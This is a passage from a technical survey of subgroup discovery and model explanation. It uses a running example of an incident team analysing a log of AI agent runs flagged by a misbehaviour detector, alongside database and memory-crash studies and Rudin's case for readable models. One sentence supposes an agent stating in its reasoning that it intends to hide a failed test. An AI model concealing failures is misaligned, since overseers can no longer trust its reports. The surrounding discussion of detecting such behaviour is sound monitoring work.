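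Duivesteijn tested whether the 1,000 best subgroups for each target value in 20 standard datasets were more than chance findings. On five datasets every subgroup passed, even at the 1% significance level. On the smallest dataset, which had 24 records, between 5% and 7% passed. To find out why the rates differed, Duivesteijn ran subgroup discovery on these results and found that the datasets with high pass rates tended to have more than five numeric attributes. Numeric attributes allow far more descriptions, so the top 1,000 are a smaller fraction of the candidates.

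The *max-T rule*, which Hämäläinen and Webb trace to Westfall and Young, uses the same shuffles but counts instead of fitting a curve. If b of B shuffled tables produce a best score at least as high as that of the real subgroup, its adjusted p-value is

(1 + b) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 999 shuffles reach the score of S, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The rule limits the family-wise error rate if no description has any real connection with the target. If some do, the guarantee also requires, roughly, that the real patterns do not alter how the other scores vary by chance.

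Whether a subgroup passes the test can depend on the quality measure. Suppose that most of the forty properties each hold for about half the runs and are unrelated to one another. A group of 5,000 runs should contain 200 flags, but the number will often be 10 higher or lower by chance. In nearly every shuffled log, at least one property will have more than B's 13 excess flags, so B will fail a max-T test based on WRAcc. S has 40 excess flags and would probably pass. If the test uses each group's own p-value as the score, B passes too, because the p-value accounts for how much the number of flags varies by chance in a group of 50.

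A thousand shuffles mean a thousand searches. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, reduce this to about ten with a method called FSR. It gives every record a new random label that is positive with a probability equal to the overall rate, runs the search and notes the best score. Estimating the average of these best scores takes far fewer repetitions than estimating the level that only 5% of them exceed. FSR therefore uses the average and adds a safety margin, which comes from a theorem about how far the best score can stray from its average. In the version that treats the number of positive labels as fixed, a subgroup must score at least

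d + √(2ω ln(4/δ) / m) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2cm))

Here d is the average best score, m the number of records, c the number of relabelled tables and δ the permitted family-wise error rate. For a target rate of μ, ω is at most μ(1 − μ). The score is the same as WRAcc. The guarantee holds for a finite number of records and tables, whereas the accuracy of a max-T threshold depends on doing enough shuffles. Another version of FSR also allows for the number of positive labels changing if the data were collected again, but it needs the records to be independent draws from one process.

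Pellegrina and Vandin compared FSR with a permutation method on 12 datasets. On six of them, the permutation method did not finish within ten days. On the other six, both methods accepted all of the 5,000 best subgroups, and FSR was about a hundred times faster. But FSR's margin is hard to exceed in a smaller log. With 10,000 runs, a flag rate of 4%, ten relabelled tables and δ = 0.05, the two square roots are 0.0058 and 0.0047. Their sum is more than twice S's score of 0.004, before d is added. A log with the same proportions would need at least 69,000 runs before FSR could accept S.

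### Real groups are not random groups

All these tests check whether a subgroup differs from a random selection of records. In 2016, van Leeuwen and Ukkonen argued in *Expect the Unexpected* that this standard is too easy to meet, because the groups a description language can pick out are rarely like random selections.

To measure the difference, they took 13 datasets and considered all groups that cover at least 5% of the records and are described by at most three conditions. They estimated how many of these groups had an average target value well above the overall average, and did the same for random groups of the same sizes. S has an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations of the target, and B has an effect of about 1.3.

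| Dataset | Minimum effect | Groups with a description | Random groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.4 | 5% | 0.08% | about 60 |
| Adult | 0.2 | 1.3% | 10⁻³² | about 10³⁰ |
| Helsinki | 1.0 | 8% | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁹⁹ |

Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen used two minimum effects for each dataset. At the higher minimum, the ratio was at least 60 in all 13 datasets. The most extreme figures are rough because they rely on a normal approximation far into the tail. When the two researchers checked the approximation on artificial data with known answers, its errors for large effects averaged about four orders of magnitude, which hardly matters when the ratio is 10⁹⁹.

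This is probably because real attributes are related to the target and to each other. If coding tasks are flagged more often than other tasks, so are the runs matched by any description that favours coding tasks, such as one that names a programming tool, a particular team or a long transcript. Thousands of descriptions then have a real association with the flags, and a test that compares them with random runs will correctly accept them all. A small p-value therefore doesn't make a description interesting.

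More data makes this worse. In a log of a million runs with a flag rate of 4%, a group of 50,000 runs with a rate of 4.5% would pass the Bonferroni correction for 10,700 candidates, but few incident teams would want to spend a week investigating a difference of half a percentage point.

One reply is to consider the size of the effect as well as the p-value, and to measure it on a holdout. Selection probably inflated the flag rate of S in the searched data, but the holdout rate does not have this bias. If long deployments have a flag rate of 11% in the holdout, the team has a reasonable estimate of how much more often the detector flags them, which is useful even if the original test was easy to pass.

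A holdout can't show whether S merely inherits its rate from a broader group. Webb's tests check for this by comparing each rule with the shorter rules it extends. In Webb's example, a rule that pregnant data miners tend to have oedema, a swelling caused by fluid, looks as strong as the rule for pregnant people in general, yet being a data miner contributes nothing. In the agent log, the detector flagged 5% of the shorter deployments and 12% of the long ones. If length made no difference among deployments, the probability of a gap this large would be less than one in a million, so S doesn't merely inherit its rate from deployments in general.

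Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen accept that significance tests remove obvious false discoveries, but their results make a failed test more informative than a passed one. A group of 25 runs with five flags fails, so the team can reasonably ignore it. If a group passes, the team still has to ask how large the effect is and whether a simpler description accounts for it.

### An audit of a language model's errors

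*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines shuffling with a holdout in a procedure called JANUS and uses it to look for patterns in the mistakes of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The target was whether an answer was wrong under a fixed scoring rule.

The analyst first fixes a list of yes/no properties without looking at the errors, then splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout. For each property, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between questions with the property and questions without it. It then makes *decoys* by shuffling the yes/no labels of randomly chosen properties, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance. If L is the number of properties and K the number of decoys, and if R properties and D decoys reach a certain difference, the estimated share of false findings among those R properties is

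(L / K) × D / R

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. It then tests the properties above that threshold on the holdout, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

In a controlled audit, the model had to find a code in a document full of linked tables. Getting from a project to its code took one lookup in some questions and three in others. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly, with an error rate of 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the one-lookup questions. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties, but five were the three-lookup chain or combinations that included it, so they amount to one pattern. The sixth was having the relevant rows near the ends of the tables, which went with a lower error rate.

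Repantis and colleagues built the long chain into the questions to make them harder, so this audit shows that JANUS can recover a strong, known pattern. It also shows how selection inflates a result, since the gap for the long chain was 67 percentage points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout.

The other two audits used questions from public benchmarks, and nobody knew in advance what the audits should find. The model got 84 of 150 questions right on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long documents. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none reached the holdout.

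SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates, returned groups on both benchmarks. On MuSiQue, its example group had an error rate of 55%, not far above the overall 44%. On LongBench v2, it found a combination of three conditions with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. The smallest group that could have that rate is 14 questions with 13 errors. The probability of at least 13 errors in a random selection of 14 questions is about 0.0007. Combining 41 properties up to three at a time gives about 11,500 candidate groups, so if each covered 14 questions, we would expect about eight such groups by chance.

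JANUS did not refute the 93% group, because it tested single properties on LongBench v2, while SliceLine searched for combinations in a different set of candidates and used all the questions. In the controlled audit, SliceLine's groups had error rates of 88% and 95%, and both included the long chain. Some of the groups it found on the benchmarks may therefore be real patterns too, but someone would have to test them on new questions.

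Repantis and colleagues also checked how often JANUS reports a pattern when there is none. They shuffled the errors 50,000 times for each audit and compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, using a limit of 10% and the same holdout check for both. The table gives the share of shuffles that led to at least one confirmed pattern.

| Audit | Properties | Decoys | Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS |
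|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 10 | 200 | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worse in every case, and the small number of decoys explains much of the result for LongBench v2. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy above the threshold counts as 0.41 false findings. JANUS can therefore select a single property only if its difference is larger than every decoy's. If the properties are as random as the decoys, the largest of the 141 differences belongs to a property 29% of the time. In the shuffled data, JANUS selected at least one property 23% of the time before the holdout check. Increasing the number of decoys to 1,000 reduced the share of shuffles with a confirmed pattern from 8.4% to 3.7%. On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six properties as JANUS in the controlled audit and none on the benchmarks,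 so the decoys offered no advantage over an established method.

The lack of findings on the benchmarks is only weak evidence that no patterns exist. In simulations with one real pattern, JANUS confirmed a difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm the pattern about 80% of the time, the difference had to be 36 or 37 points with samples like those of the controlled audit and MuSiQue, and 46 or 47 points with a sample like that of LongBench v2. An incident team with a hundred checked cases would face similar limits.

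A larger sample would help, but S would still fail the JANUS test, because its flag rate is 8.4 points above the rate elsewhere and JANUS requires a difference of at least ten points in the holdout. That minimum may suit a model that gets 40% of its answers wrong, but a team with flags on only 4% of runs should set a lower one before it looks at the holdout.

### Sixty flags or three jobs

The probabilities given so far for S treat its runs as separate events. But agents often retry failed jobs, and each attempt may get its own row in the log. Suppose the 60 flags in S come from three jobs that the agent attempted 20 times each, and the detector flagged every attempt. Those 60 flags then provide about as much evidence as three separate events.

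Suppose the whole log works this way, with 500 jobs of 20 runs each, and the detector flags either all the runs of a job or none. The 400 flags then come from 20 jobs, or 4% of the total. Three of the 25 jobs in S have flags, compared with an average of one expected by chance. A random selection of 25 jobs would include three or more with flags about 7% of the time, so the p-value rises from less than one in ten trillion to about 0.07, even before correcting for the number of candidates.

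None of the tests described above would detect the problem if the team applied them to individual runs. Shuffling flags one by one scatters those from a job's 20 attempts across the log, so the shuffled logs never contain such clumps and the clump in S looks extraordinary. A random holdout also fails, because about ten attempts of each job end up in each half. The description then matches the same three jobs in the holdout and appears to pass a test on new data. Repantis and colleagues note that their error checks do not cover clustered observations.

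The remedy is to treat each job as one unit, which means counting it once, keeping all its runs on the same side of the split and moving their flags together when shuffling. This requires a job identifier in the log. Grouping by job may not be enough if different jobs share a cause, such as a tool that was broken for one afternoon. In that case, a holdout from a later month is a stricter test, because runs from that afternoon can't appear on both sides of the split.

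If S passes with jobs as the unit, and the excess is still large in the later month, the team can set aside chance as the explanation. It has then shown that long deployments are associated with the recorded target, which here is the detector's flag. The explanation could still be misbehaviour, false alarms or a faulty agent version, since S could pass these tests in all three cases.

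## Mining incident records without an opaque model

False alarms can explain the flags in S only because a learned model produced them. If the target is something a clock or an error log recorded, a subgroup describes the events themselves. The French software company Infologic has produced two studies of this kind, one on slow database queries (2021) and one on memory crashes (2023).

Infologic sells business software to food manufacturers and maintains their servers. Until about 2020, each customer's installation had its own probes, which reacted only when a measurement crossed a preset limit, and engineers struggled to compare the same symptom across customers. The company then began collecting the data centrally, so a search could cover hundreds of servers at once (Remil, 2023, *A Data Mining Perspective on Explainable AIOps with Applications to Software Maintenance*).

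### A week of slow queries

The query study covered one week on more than 400 databases. The monitoring system kept only queries that ran for more than five seconds, which left 148,796 queries with 8,691 attributes. A parser produced most of the attributes by counting how often each table and field appeared in each clause, so filtering on a date and displaying that date counted as different attributes. The others included measures of how many sessions were waiting for resources.

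Remil and colleagues ran four searches on different parts of this table. Some of the subgroups they found are below, with field names put into plain words.

| Data searched | Target | Subgroup | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,149 queries on large sales servers | Running time | Filters on one audit field | 8 | Median 161 times the overall median |
| Same | Same | Reads one table of sales totals | 451 | Median 21 times the overall median |
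| 48,823 queries on the busiest table | Over 10 seconds (about 60%) | Filters on a synchronisation field AND connection limit below 200 | 20,668 | About 99% slow |
| 3,031 queries on one software version | Competing processes (about 6%) | One server AND high values on two waiting measures | 51 | About 94% affected |
| 26,735 queries on servers with frequent blockages | Blocked-session alert (about 4%) | Connection pool almost full | 124 | About 99% affected |
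| Same | Same | Joins one particular table | 7 | 100% affected |

Every logged query took more than five seconds, so the overall median must also exceed five seconds. The eight queries in the first row therefore had a median running time of more than 13 minutes.

For running time, the researchers scored subgroups by their size and the difference in medians. When they used means instead, the search also returned groups of 602 and 719 queries whose average running time was six times the overall average. Many queries in those groups had finished quickly, but a few very slow ones had raised the average.

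For each search, they tried several measures and kept the one whose results looked relevant and readable. This is sensible for exploration, but it makes chance patterns more likely to appear on the list, and the paper reports no holdout test or correction for the number of candidates. The seven queries in the last row show why chance is hard to rule out. If each had an independent 4% chance of coinciding with a blocked-session alert, all seven would do so about once in six billion tries. But one blockage can hold up many queries at once, so the seven may amount to a single event.

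The five-second limit also affects the results, because the search compares slow queries with very slow ones. Suppose a table receives a million queries, and only 100 take more than five seconds, all of them more than ten. Every logged query on that table is then very slow, although 99.99% of the table's queries were fast. To know how often a given kind of query causes trouble, the administrators need the unlogged queries too.

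The researchers then traced most of the long running times for the table of sales totals to queries that filtered on either of two fields. The paper reports no repairs, and in 2021 the company was still building the method into its supervision system.

### Memory crashes and their context

The second study had a more complicated target. A running Java program keeps its data in memory as objects. Each object belongs to a class, and classes are grouped into packages, which can sit inside larger packages. If the objects fill the available memory, the program fails with an out-of-memory error. Engineers can then list how much memory each class used, but the largest class may be one that is always large, and the fault may be spread across a whole package.

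In *Mining Java Memory Errors using Subjective Interesting Subgroups with Hierarchical Targets*, Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2023) collected about 4,000 memory snapshots from some 350 servers over three months. After preparation, 3,320 remained, each with 14 attributes such as server type, software version and memory limit. The target was the whole tree of class and package sizes. Each result therefore pairs a description of a group of snapshots with a set of classes or packages that are unexpectedly large in them. No member of that set may contain another, because a package's size already includes the classes inside it.

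The team also took weekly snapshots of healthy servers to learn what sizes to expect. These snapshots provided a comparison that the query log lacked.

### Scoring a pattern by surprise

*Subjective interestingness* compares a subgroup with what the analyst already expects, rather than with the rest of the table as the quality measures described so far do. In *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010), De Bie credits the concept to Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, who in 1995 represented an analyst's prior knowledge as a set of beliefs, each held with some degree of confidence.

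Lijffijt, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Subjectively Interesting Subgroup Discovery on Real-valued Targets*, illustrate the newer version with crime figures for 1,994 US districts. Their top subgroup consists of districts where many mothers were unmarried when they gave birth. It covers 20.5% of the data, and its average violent crime rate is 0.53 on the dataset's scale, against 0.24 overall. Someone with no expectations learns a lot from this pattern, but a criminologist may have known it for years. The score is

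interestingness = information content / description length

The *information content* of a pattern is the negative logarithm of its probability under a *background distribution*, which represents the analyst's expectations. The method uses the maximum-entropy distribution that fits the expectations the analyst has stated, so it assumes nothing further. The *description length* measures how hard the pattern is to understand.

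In the memory study, the stated expectation for a class is its average size m on healthy servers. The maximum entropy distribution for a whole number with a known average is geometric, and the probability of a size of at least x is

(m / (1 + m))^x

For example, engineers expect text strings to take up about 160 megabytes. The probability of 513 megabytes or more is then about 4%, which corresponds to 4.6 bits of information. The probability of 200 megabytes or more is 29%, so that size would hardly count as surprising, even if strings on healthy servers never strayed more than five megabytes from 160. This is because the distribution uses the average and ignores the usual variation. The method can therefore miss small but abnormal increases, though this matters less for crashes, where the increases are usually very large.

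For a whole subgroup, Remil and colleagues use the size that 80% of its snapshots reach or exceed, so a few extreme snapshots can't produce a high score. They add up the information over all the snapshots and listed classes. The description length increases with the number of conditions and the depth of each class in the tree, since engineers recognise a general package more easily than a class four levels down.

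After the analyst has seen a pattern, the program updates the background distribution. It assigns an 80% probability to sizes at or above the reported level in those snapshots and adjusts the expected sizes of the packages above and the classes below. Then it searches again. Updating the distribution reduced the share of redundant patterns, by the researchers' own measure, from more than 60% to about 4%.

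The same idea would change the ranking in the agent log. Measured against the overall flag rate of 4%, S still scores 40 bits and B 28. Suppose the team already knows that the detector flags 6.75% of deployments and 3.3% of other runs. S then scores only about 13 bits, because the team expected much of its excess. If none of B's runs are deployments, B rises to about 31 bits and ranks first. After the team has read about B, B's score drops to almost nothing and S ranks first again.

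This is useful to an engineer who doesn't want to see the same finding twice, but the score is only as good as the expectations behind it. If a team wrongly believes that 12% is a normal rate for long deployments, S won't make the list. An outside investigator with different expectations would get a different list from the same log, so anyone who publishes the ranking should also publish the expectations.

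### What the engineers did with the memory patterns

Remil and colleagues searched for descriptions with up to four conditions and kept 20 patterns, of which they discuss the top four.

The first subgroup concerned a single server, where two packages had grown to more than 40 times their expected size. Their growth suggested that code was bypassing the usual database layer and loading too many objects, and old maintenance tickets confirmed this. The second covered 85 snapshots from factory servers with more than 97 weekly users. A class connected with product quality took up over 100 times its expected space, and customers had already named that class in tickets. The third covered 183 snapshots and involved a general-purpose Java class, but the paper gives no diagnosis.

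The fourth led the engineers to a new fault. A package that manages access rights was about 26 times its expected size. They tracked it over time and found a memory leak that had been growing for several weeks and that no other monitoring tool had detected. The package name helped them find the bug in the source code. They made a temporary fix and began taking regular snapshots to watch the package's size. The company also added some of the patterns to its rule-based maintenance engine.

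The leak is the best evidence in either study that subgroup discovery can help with real incidents, because the pattern came first and the engineers then confirmed it with other data. The first two patterns are weaker evidence, because the team saw them and then matched them to known problems. The researchers also don't report how many of the other 16 patterns were useful, or how long an engineer would have needed to find the leak without the method.

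Both studies also come from one company, whose own staff judged the results. The more recent JANUS audit also needed no detector, but its records were test questions, not incidents in a working system. Practice may be lagging behind the research. *Divisi* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for exploring subgroups, reports interviews with three data scientists with long experience of subgroup analysis, all of whom relied mainly on prior knowledge and improvised charts. Remil had already concluded from the work at Infologic that adoption is hard because the description language, the search and the quality measure must all suit the problem, and because users also want visualisation and a way to give feedback.

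### From a set of subgroups to a classifier

Infologic's engineers turned some patterns into monitoring rules, and for one of the query searches, subgroups could almost replace a detector. An alert for every query in the group of 20,668 would be right about 99% of the time and would catch about 70% of the slow queries on the busiest table, at least in the week of data used for the search.

But another subgroup from the same search, with 20,675 queries, also contains about 70% of the slow ones. At least 40% of all the slow queries must belong to both groups, so adding the second rule to the first may catch few new cases. By contrast, the four subgroups from the blocked-session search contain at most about 270 of the roughly 1,070 affected queries, leaving about three quarters undescribed.

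Overlaps and gaps do no harm in a set of descriptions, but they do in a classifier. A *rule-list classifier* removes them in the same way as a subgroup list, with a fixed order and a default entry. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that the 400 flagged runs in the agent log are exactly the real incidents, and that no run belongs to both S and B. The list could look like this:

| Rule | Runs | Incidents | Rate |
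|---|---|---|---|
| If the run calls the external tool | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Otherwise, if it is a deployment longer than two hours | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Otherwise | 9,450 | 325 | 3.4% |

A new run that meets both conditions gets a rate of 30%, because the rule for the external tool comes first. With the rules in the other order, it would get 12%. The subgroups alone don't determine which rate is right.

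The team also has to decide which rates justify an alert. If it raises an alert only when an incident is more likely than not, it will never raise one, since no rate exceeds 50%. If missing an incident is r times as bad as a false alarm, the team should raise an alert whenever the rate is above 1 / (1 + r). For r = 10 the threshold is 9%, and using the list catches 75 of the 400 incidents, with 475 false alarms. For r = 30 the threshold falls to 3.2%, and the team should raise an alert for every run, so the list no longer affects the decision.

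A learner built for prediction would choose its rules differently, because it must also handle the 325 incidents under the default. *Robust subgroup discovery* illustrates the difference with a list for 101 animals. One entry, "milk = no", covers eight animals, half of them reptiles and half amphibians. That mix is very unusual compared with the whole table, so the entry is a good subgroup, but it can't be used to predict whether a new animal is a reptile or an amphibian.

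The last entry in the same list reads "feathers = no" and contains only mammals, because earlier entries have already removed the animals without a backbone, those that don't breathe, the birds and the remaining animals that give no milk. On its own, the rule would classify a trout as a mammal. *Discovering outstanding subgroup lists for numeric targets using MDL* (2020) acknowledges that having to read subgroups in order makes them slightly less interpretable. With five entries the loss is small, but a list with enough rules to match a good detector could be much harder to follow.

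The condition "longer than two hours" works for describing past runs, but a live monitor can't apply it until a run has lasted two hours.

### Rare incidents and free text

Serious incidents are usually much rarer than 4%. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 runs are real incidents, and three of the ten fall in one group of 50 runs. The incident rate in that group is 60 times the overall rate. Even so, the probability of three or more by chance is about 0.000014, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000047 for 10,700 candidates. Splitting the log in half would leave about five incidents for the search and five for the test. If the rule defining the group were used as a detector, it would produce 47 false alarms and three correct alerts, and miss the other seven incidents.

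With only ten cases, people can read every transcript, and they will probably learn more from that than from any search. A description of the group of 50 could still help them decide which other runs to read. A learned detector is also hard to train on ten examples, but it can use information a language model has already learned about harmful behaviour, whereas subgroup discovery can use only the table.

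The table may also leave out the evidence. An agent might write in its reasoning that it intends to hide a failed test, while its run time, tools and error codes look normal, so no combination of those attributes would pick out the run. This problem did not arise in the query study because database queries follow a strict grammar, which let a parser turn their text into columns. Transcripts and incident reports have no such grammar. According to Remil, Infologic's maintenance tickets mix ordinary prose with screenshots, pasted logs and fragments of code.

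*Subgroup Discovery in Unstructured Data* (2022) connects this problem with concept discovery, because a person or program has to identify meaningful properties before a search can combine them. Keyword counts are transparent but miss a lot, as the search for "dangerous" and "sorry" in refusals showed. A language model can find more, but the descriptions then depend on an opaque model even if the target does not.

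Infologic receives more than ten thousand crash reports a day, and its engineers want to know whether the bug behind each one has appeared before. Remil concludes that subgroup discovery can't address this task, because the task requires finding the old reports most similar to a new one, while subgroup discovery finds the circumstances in which some outcome is common. The thesis instead uses a learned index, which looks up near-duplicate reports without comparing the new one with every report on file.

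## Summarising what an opaque detector does

The study of incident triage at Infologic started from a learned model, unlike the study of slow queries, which needed none. In *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery*, Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues (2021) compared five kinds of model on the company's 170,000 reports and chose a neural network, which scored best.

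A common way to summarise such a model is to fit a *stand-in*, a second model that is simple enough to read and is trained to reproduce the opaque model's outputs instead of the true answers. *Fidelity* is how closely the stand-in reproduces those outputs, whether or not they are right.

When flags are rare, high fidelity can be weak evidence that a stand-in describes the detector well. In the agent log, a stand-in that never flags anything agrees with the detector on 96% of the runs, while one that flags every run in S agrees on 92%. But the F1 score for matching the detector's flags is 0 for the first stand-in and 0.13 for the second. Neither is a good stand-in, but only the one based on S provides any information about the detector.

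Simplicity does not indicate that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations of models and tested whether quality scores ranked the intact versions higher. Two established scores, which reward an explanation for concentrating on a few attributes, failed to do so about two thirds of the time. A more direct check turns the explanation into a predictor and compares its output with the model's on held-out records. This check ranked the intact version higher in 97% of comparisons.

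### From 2,000 explanations to 25

One stand-in for the whole triage network was too crude, and a separate one for every decision would have been too many to read. SplitSD4X, the program that Remil and colleagues wrote, looks for groups of reports that can share a stand-in. It works as follows:

1. For each report, build a set of 250 points, made up of the report itself and 249 invented neighbours. The program creates the neighbours by adding random variation to the report's attributes. The variation follows the correlations in the real data but is smaller, so that the neighbours stay close. The network then gives each team's probability for every point.
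2. Put all the reports in one group and fit a stand-in to their points by *ridge regression*. This predicts each team's probability as a weighted sum of the attributes, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, the weights would be unstable because many words tend to occur together.
3. Try cutting the group in two at every value of every attribute, for example into reports with and without the word "stock", and fit a new stand-in on each side.
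4. Keep the cut that reduces the total error most.
5. Repeat this with whichever group offers the largest reduction, until there are K groups or no cut helps.

The error, or loss, of a group s is

L(s) = Σ (b(x) − w(x))²

where b(x) is the probability the network gives a team at point x and w(x) is the stand-in's estimate. The sum runs over all teams and over all the points built from the group's reports.

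Finding the best possible set of groups is NP-hard, so the program makes one cut at a time. If the stand-ins are fitted only to minimise the loss, a cut cannot increase it, because both halves could keep the old stand-in. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, which removes this guarantee, so the program checks that each cut reduces the loss.

The method of Remil and colleagues produces something closer to a regression tree with a small linear model in each leaf, although they present it as subgroup discovery. Every report ends up in exactly one group, including reports that the network handles normally. A group is therefore a region where one formula approximates the network fairly well, rather than one where some outcome is unusually common.

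The researchers tested this on 2,000 reports that the network had not trained on and allowed up to 200 groups. The run took about three hours. The error fell steeply over the first few cuts and then levelled off, and a standard rule for finding the bend in such a curve gave 25 groups. The 25 stand-ins matched the network's top choice of team with an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for 2,000 separate stand-ins. The 25 were also fairly different from one another. In 93% of pairs, the weights had a cosine similarity of 0.4 or less, where 1 means the same direction.

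So the grouping lost almost nothing compared with separate explanations. But the 0.88 match is imperfect, and the grouping also misses whatever the separate stand-ins miss. The program chose the cuts to suit these 2,000 reports, and the paper describes no check of the 25 groups on any others.

The researchers illustrate the result with four groups. One contains reports whose summary mentions "stock" but not "stats", and about 41% of these belong to the stock team. In another, from supervision servers, the word "daemon" points to the electronic data interchange team, which makes sense because daemons carry out all of that team's operations. In a third, the word "functionality" makes the technical team more likely when it appears in the title but, oddly, less likely when it appears in the summary. Knowing about this oddity could help the developers improve the network.

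One of the paper's questions was whether the groups are interpretable and help practitioners understand the network. The researchers based their answer on their own reading of these four examples. They did not ask engineers to predict the network's choice or spot its mistakes, with or without the summaries.

### Reports that nobody wrote

The 2,000 real reports and their neighbours make 500,000 points, of which 99.6% are invented. The neighbours are useful, for example, when "disk" and "full" always occur together in real reports, because only an invented report with one word and not the other can show which of them the network responds to.

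Many of the randomly generated neighbours could not represent real reports. Most of the attributes are word weights, which are zero when a report lacks the word and positive when it contains it. When a word is absent, random variation drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero makes its weight negative half the time. The published procedure includes a step for turning categories back into valid values, but no such step is described for word weights. Real reports lack thousands of words, but even if a report lacked only ten and their weights varied independently, only one neighbour in 1,024 would, on average, have no negative weight among the ten.

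The network was never trained on negative values for the word "disk". According to Selbæk and Hammer, neural networks extrapolate beyond their training data and can return inflated or deflated values there, whereas models built from decision trees stay within the range of values they learned. They suggest that this explains a pattern in their own results, but did not test it directly.

A stand-in with a low loss can also make a serious error. Suppose its estimate of one team's probability is off by 2 percentage points on each of the 249 neighbours and by 50 percentage points on the report itself. The root-mean-square error over all 250 cases is less than 4 percentage points, but the stand-in may predict the wrong team for the report, which is the only one of the 250 that anyone sent.

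The neighbours also make the descriptions less precise. For a group defined by the absence of "stats", about half the neighbours have a positive weight for that word, so they fall outside the description, but the stand-in is still fitted to them.

The sizes of SplitSD4X's weights also need caution, because the weights are probably a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. SplitSD4X uses the same ridge penalty as LIME, a widely used tool that explains single decisions and also fits simple models to artificial neighbours. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison of four explanation methods on 13 datasets, LIME reproduced the models worst. Its R² (the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the explanation reproduces) was 0.26 below that of SHAP, the best method. The gap shrank to 0.06 when the researchers rescaled the effects of each attribute. They attribute this to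 the ridge penalty, which had made LIME's weights too small.

An incident team can avoid the worst of these problems by measuring fidelity on real records that it didn't use to fit the stand-in. If the stand-in still matches the detector well, the team can use it to predict the detector's output for similar records. That output may still be wrong, since a faithful stand-in reproduces the detector's mistakes too.

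### Rudin's case for readable models

A good match also leaves open how the network reaches its output, which is one reason some researchers reject the whole approach. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can read in the first place, both for high-stakes decisions and for troubleshooting. The argument has five premises:

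1. When data is structured and its attributes are meaningful, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones.
2. An explanation can't match an opaque model completely. If it did, it could replace the model.
3. Even an explanation that matches may leave out so much that it makes no sense.
4. People struggle to combine an opaque score with information that is not in the database.
5. An opaque model with an explanation attached makes the process more complicated, and so more open to human error. Anyone troubleshooting it has two models to check.

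Rudin supports the claim about accuracy with the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Rudin also argues more generally that a finite dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. This conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular task.

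The triage study looks like a counterexample, but at least one of the three scores it reports for the network must be wrong. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.82 for the network at naming the right team out of 30, compared with 0.73 for logistic regression, a readable model. It also gives the network a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.77, which would allow an F1 score of at most about 0.81.

Recall, averaged as in the paper, is the share of reports sent to the right team. The network sent 77% to the right team, logistic regression 72% and naive Bayes 75%. The researchers count the last two models as readable. At Infologic's average of about 24,000 reports a year, the network would route about 1,200 more reports correctly than logistic regression and 500 more than naive Bayes. The network's advantage is larger if the recall is the misprint. When each model could name three teams, the F1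 scores were 0.96 for the network and 0.94 for both readable models, so an engineer who chooses from a shortlist would gain little from the network.

The study also doesn't test Rudin's claim under the conditions Rudin sets. The researchers kept up to 10,000 terms from the titles and up to 10,000 from the summaries. With 30 teams, logistic regression could have 600,000 weights, too many for anyone to read usefully. The researchers also didn't try the process Rudin recommends, in which analysts study a readable model's results, improve the data and refit the model. Rudin took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data included free-text trouble tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models were simple ones.

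Selbæk and Hammer made a broader comparison on ordinary tables, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The opaque models averaged 0.917. A spline model, which is readable because it adds up one curve per attribute, averaged 0.900. A predictor rebuilt from SHAP explanations of the opaque models reached 0.895.

The opaque models were slightly better, so Rudin's first premise holds only approximately on these datasets. But the rebuilt predictor did no better than the spline model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between attributes, which an explanation that adds up separate effects cannot express. Such an explanation then leaves out the advantage that justifies keeping the opaque model. SplitSD4X can capture some interactions because its weights differ between groups. Remil and colleagues report how often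 its 25 stand-ins match the network, but not how often they name the right team. If the stand-ins came close to the network's score on that measure, Infologic could use them instead.

### How wrong an explanation may be

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" applies well to SplitSD4X, whose groups cover every report, but less well to a single subgroup. If the detector flags all runs that call a certain forbidden command, a rule describing this is exactly right for those runs, but it cannot replace the detector on the others.

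Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users may not know when. In the agent log, such an explanation would differ from the detector on 1,000 runs, more than twice the number that the detector flagged.

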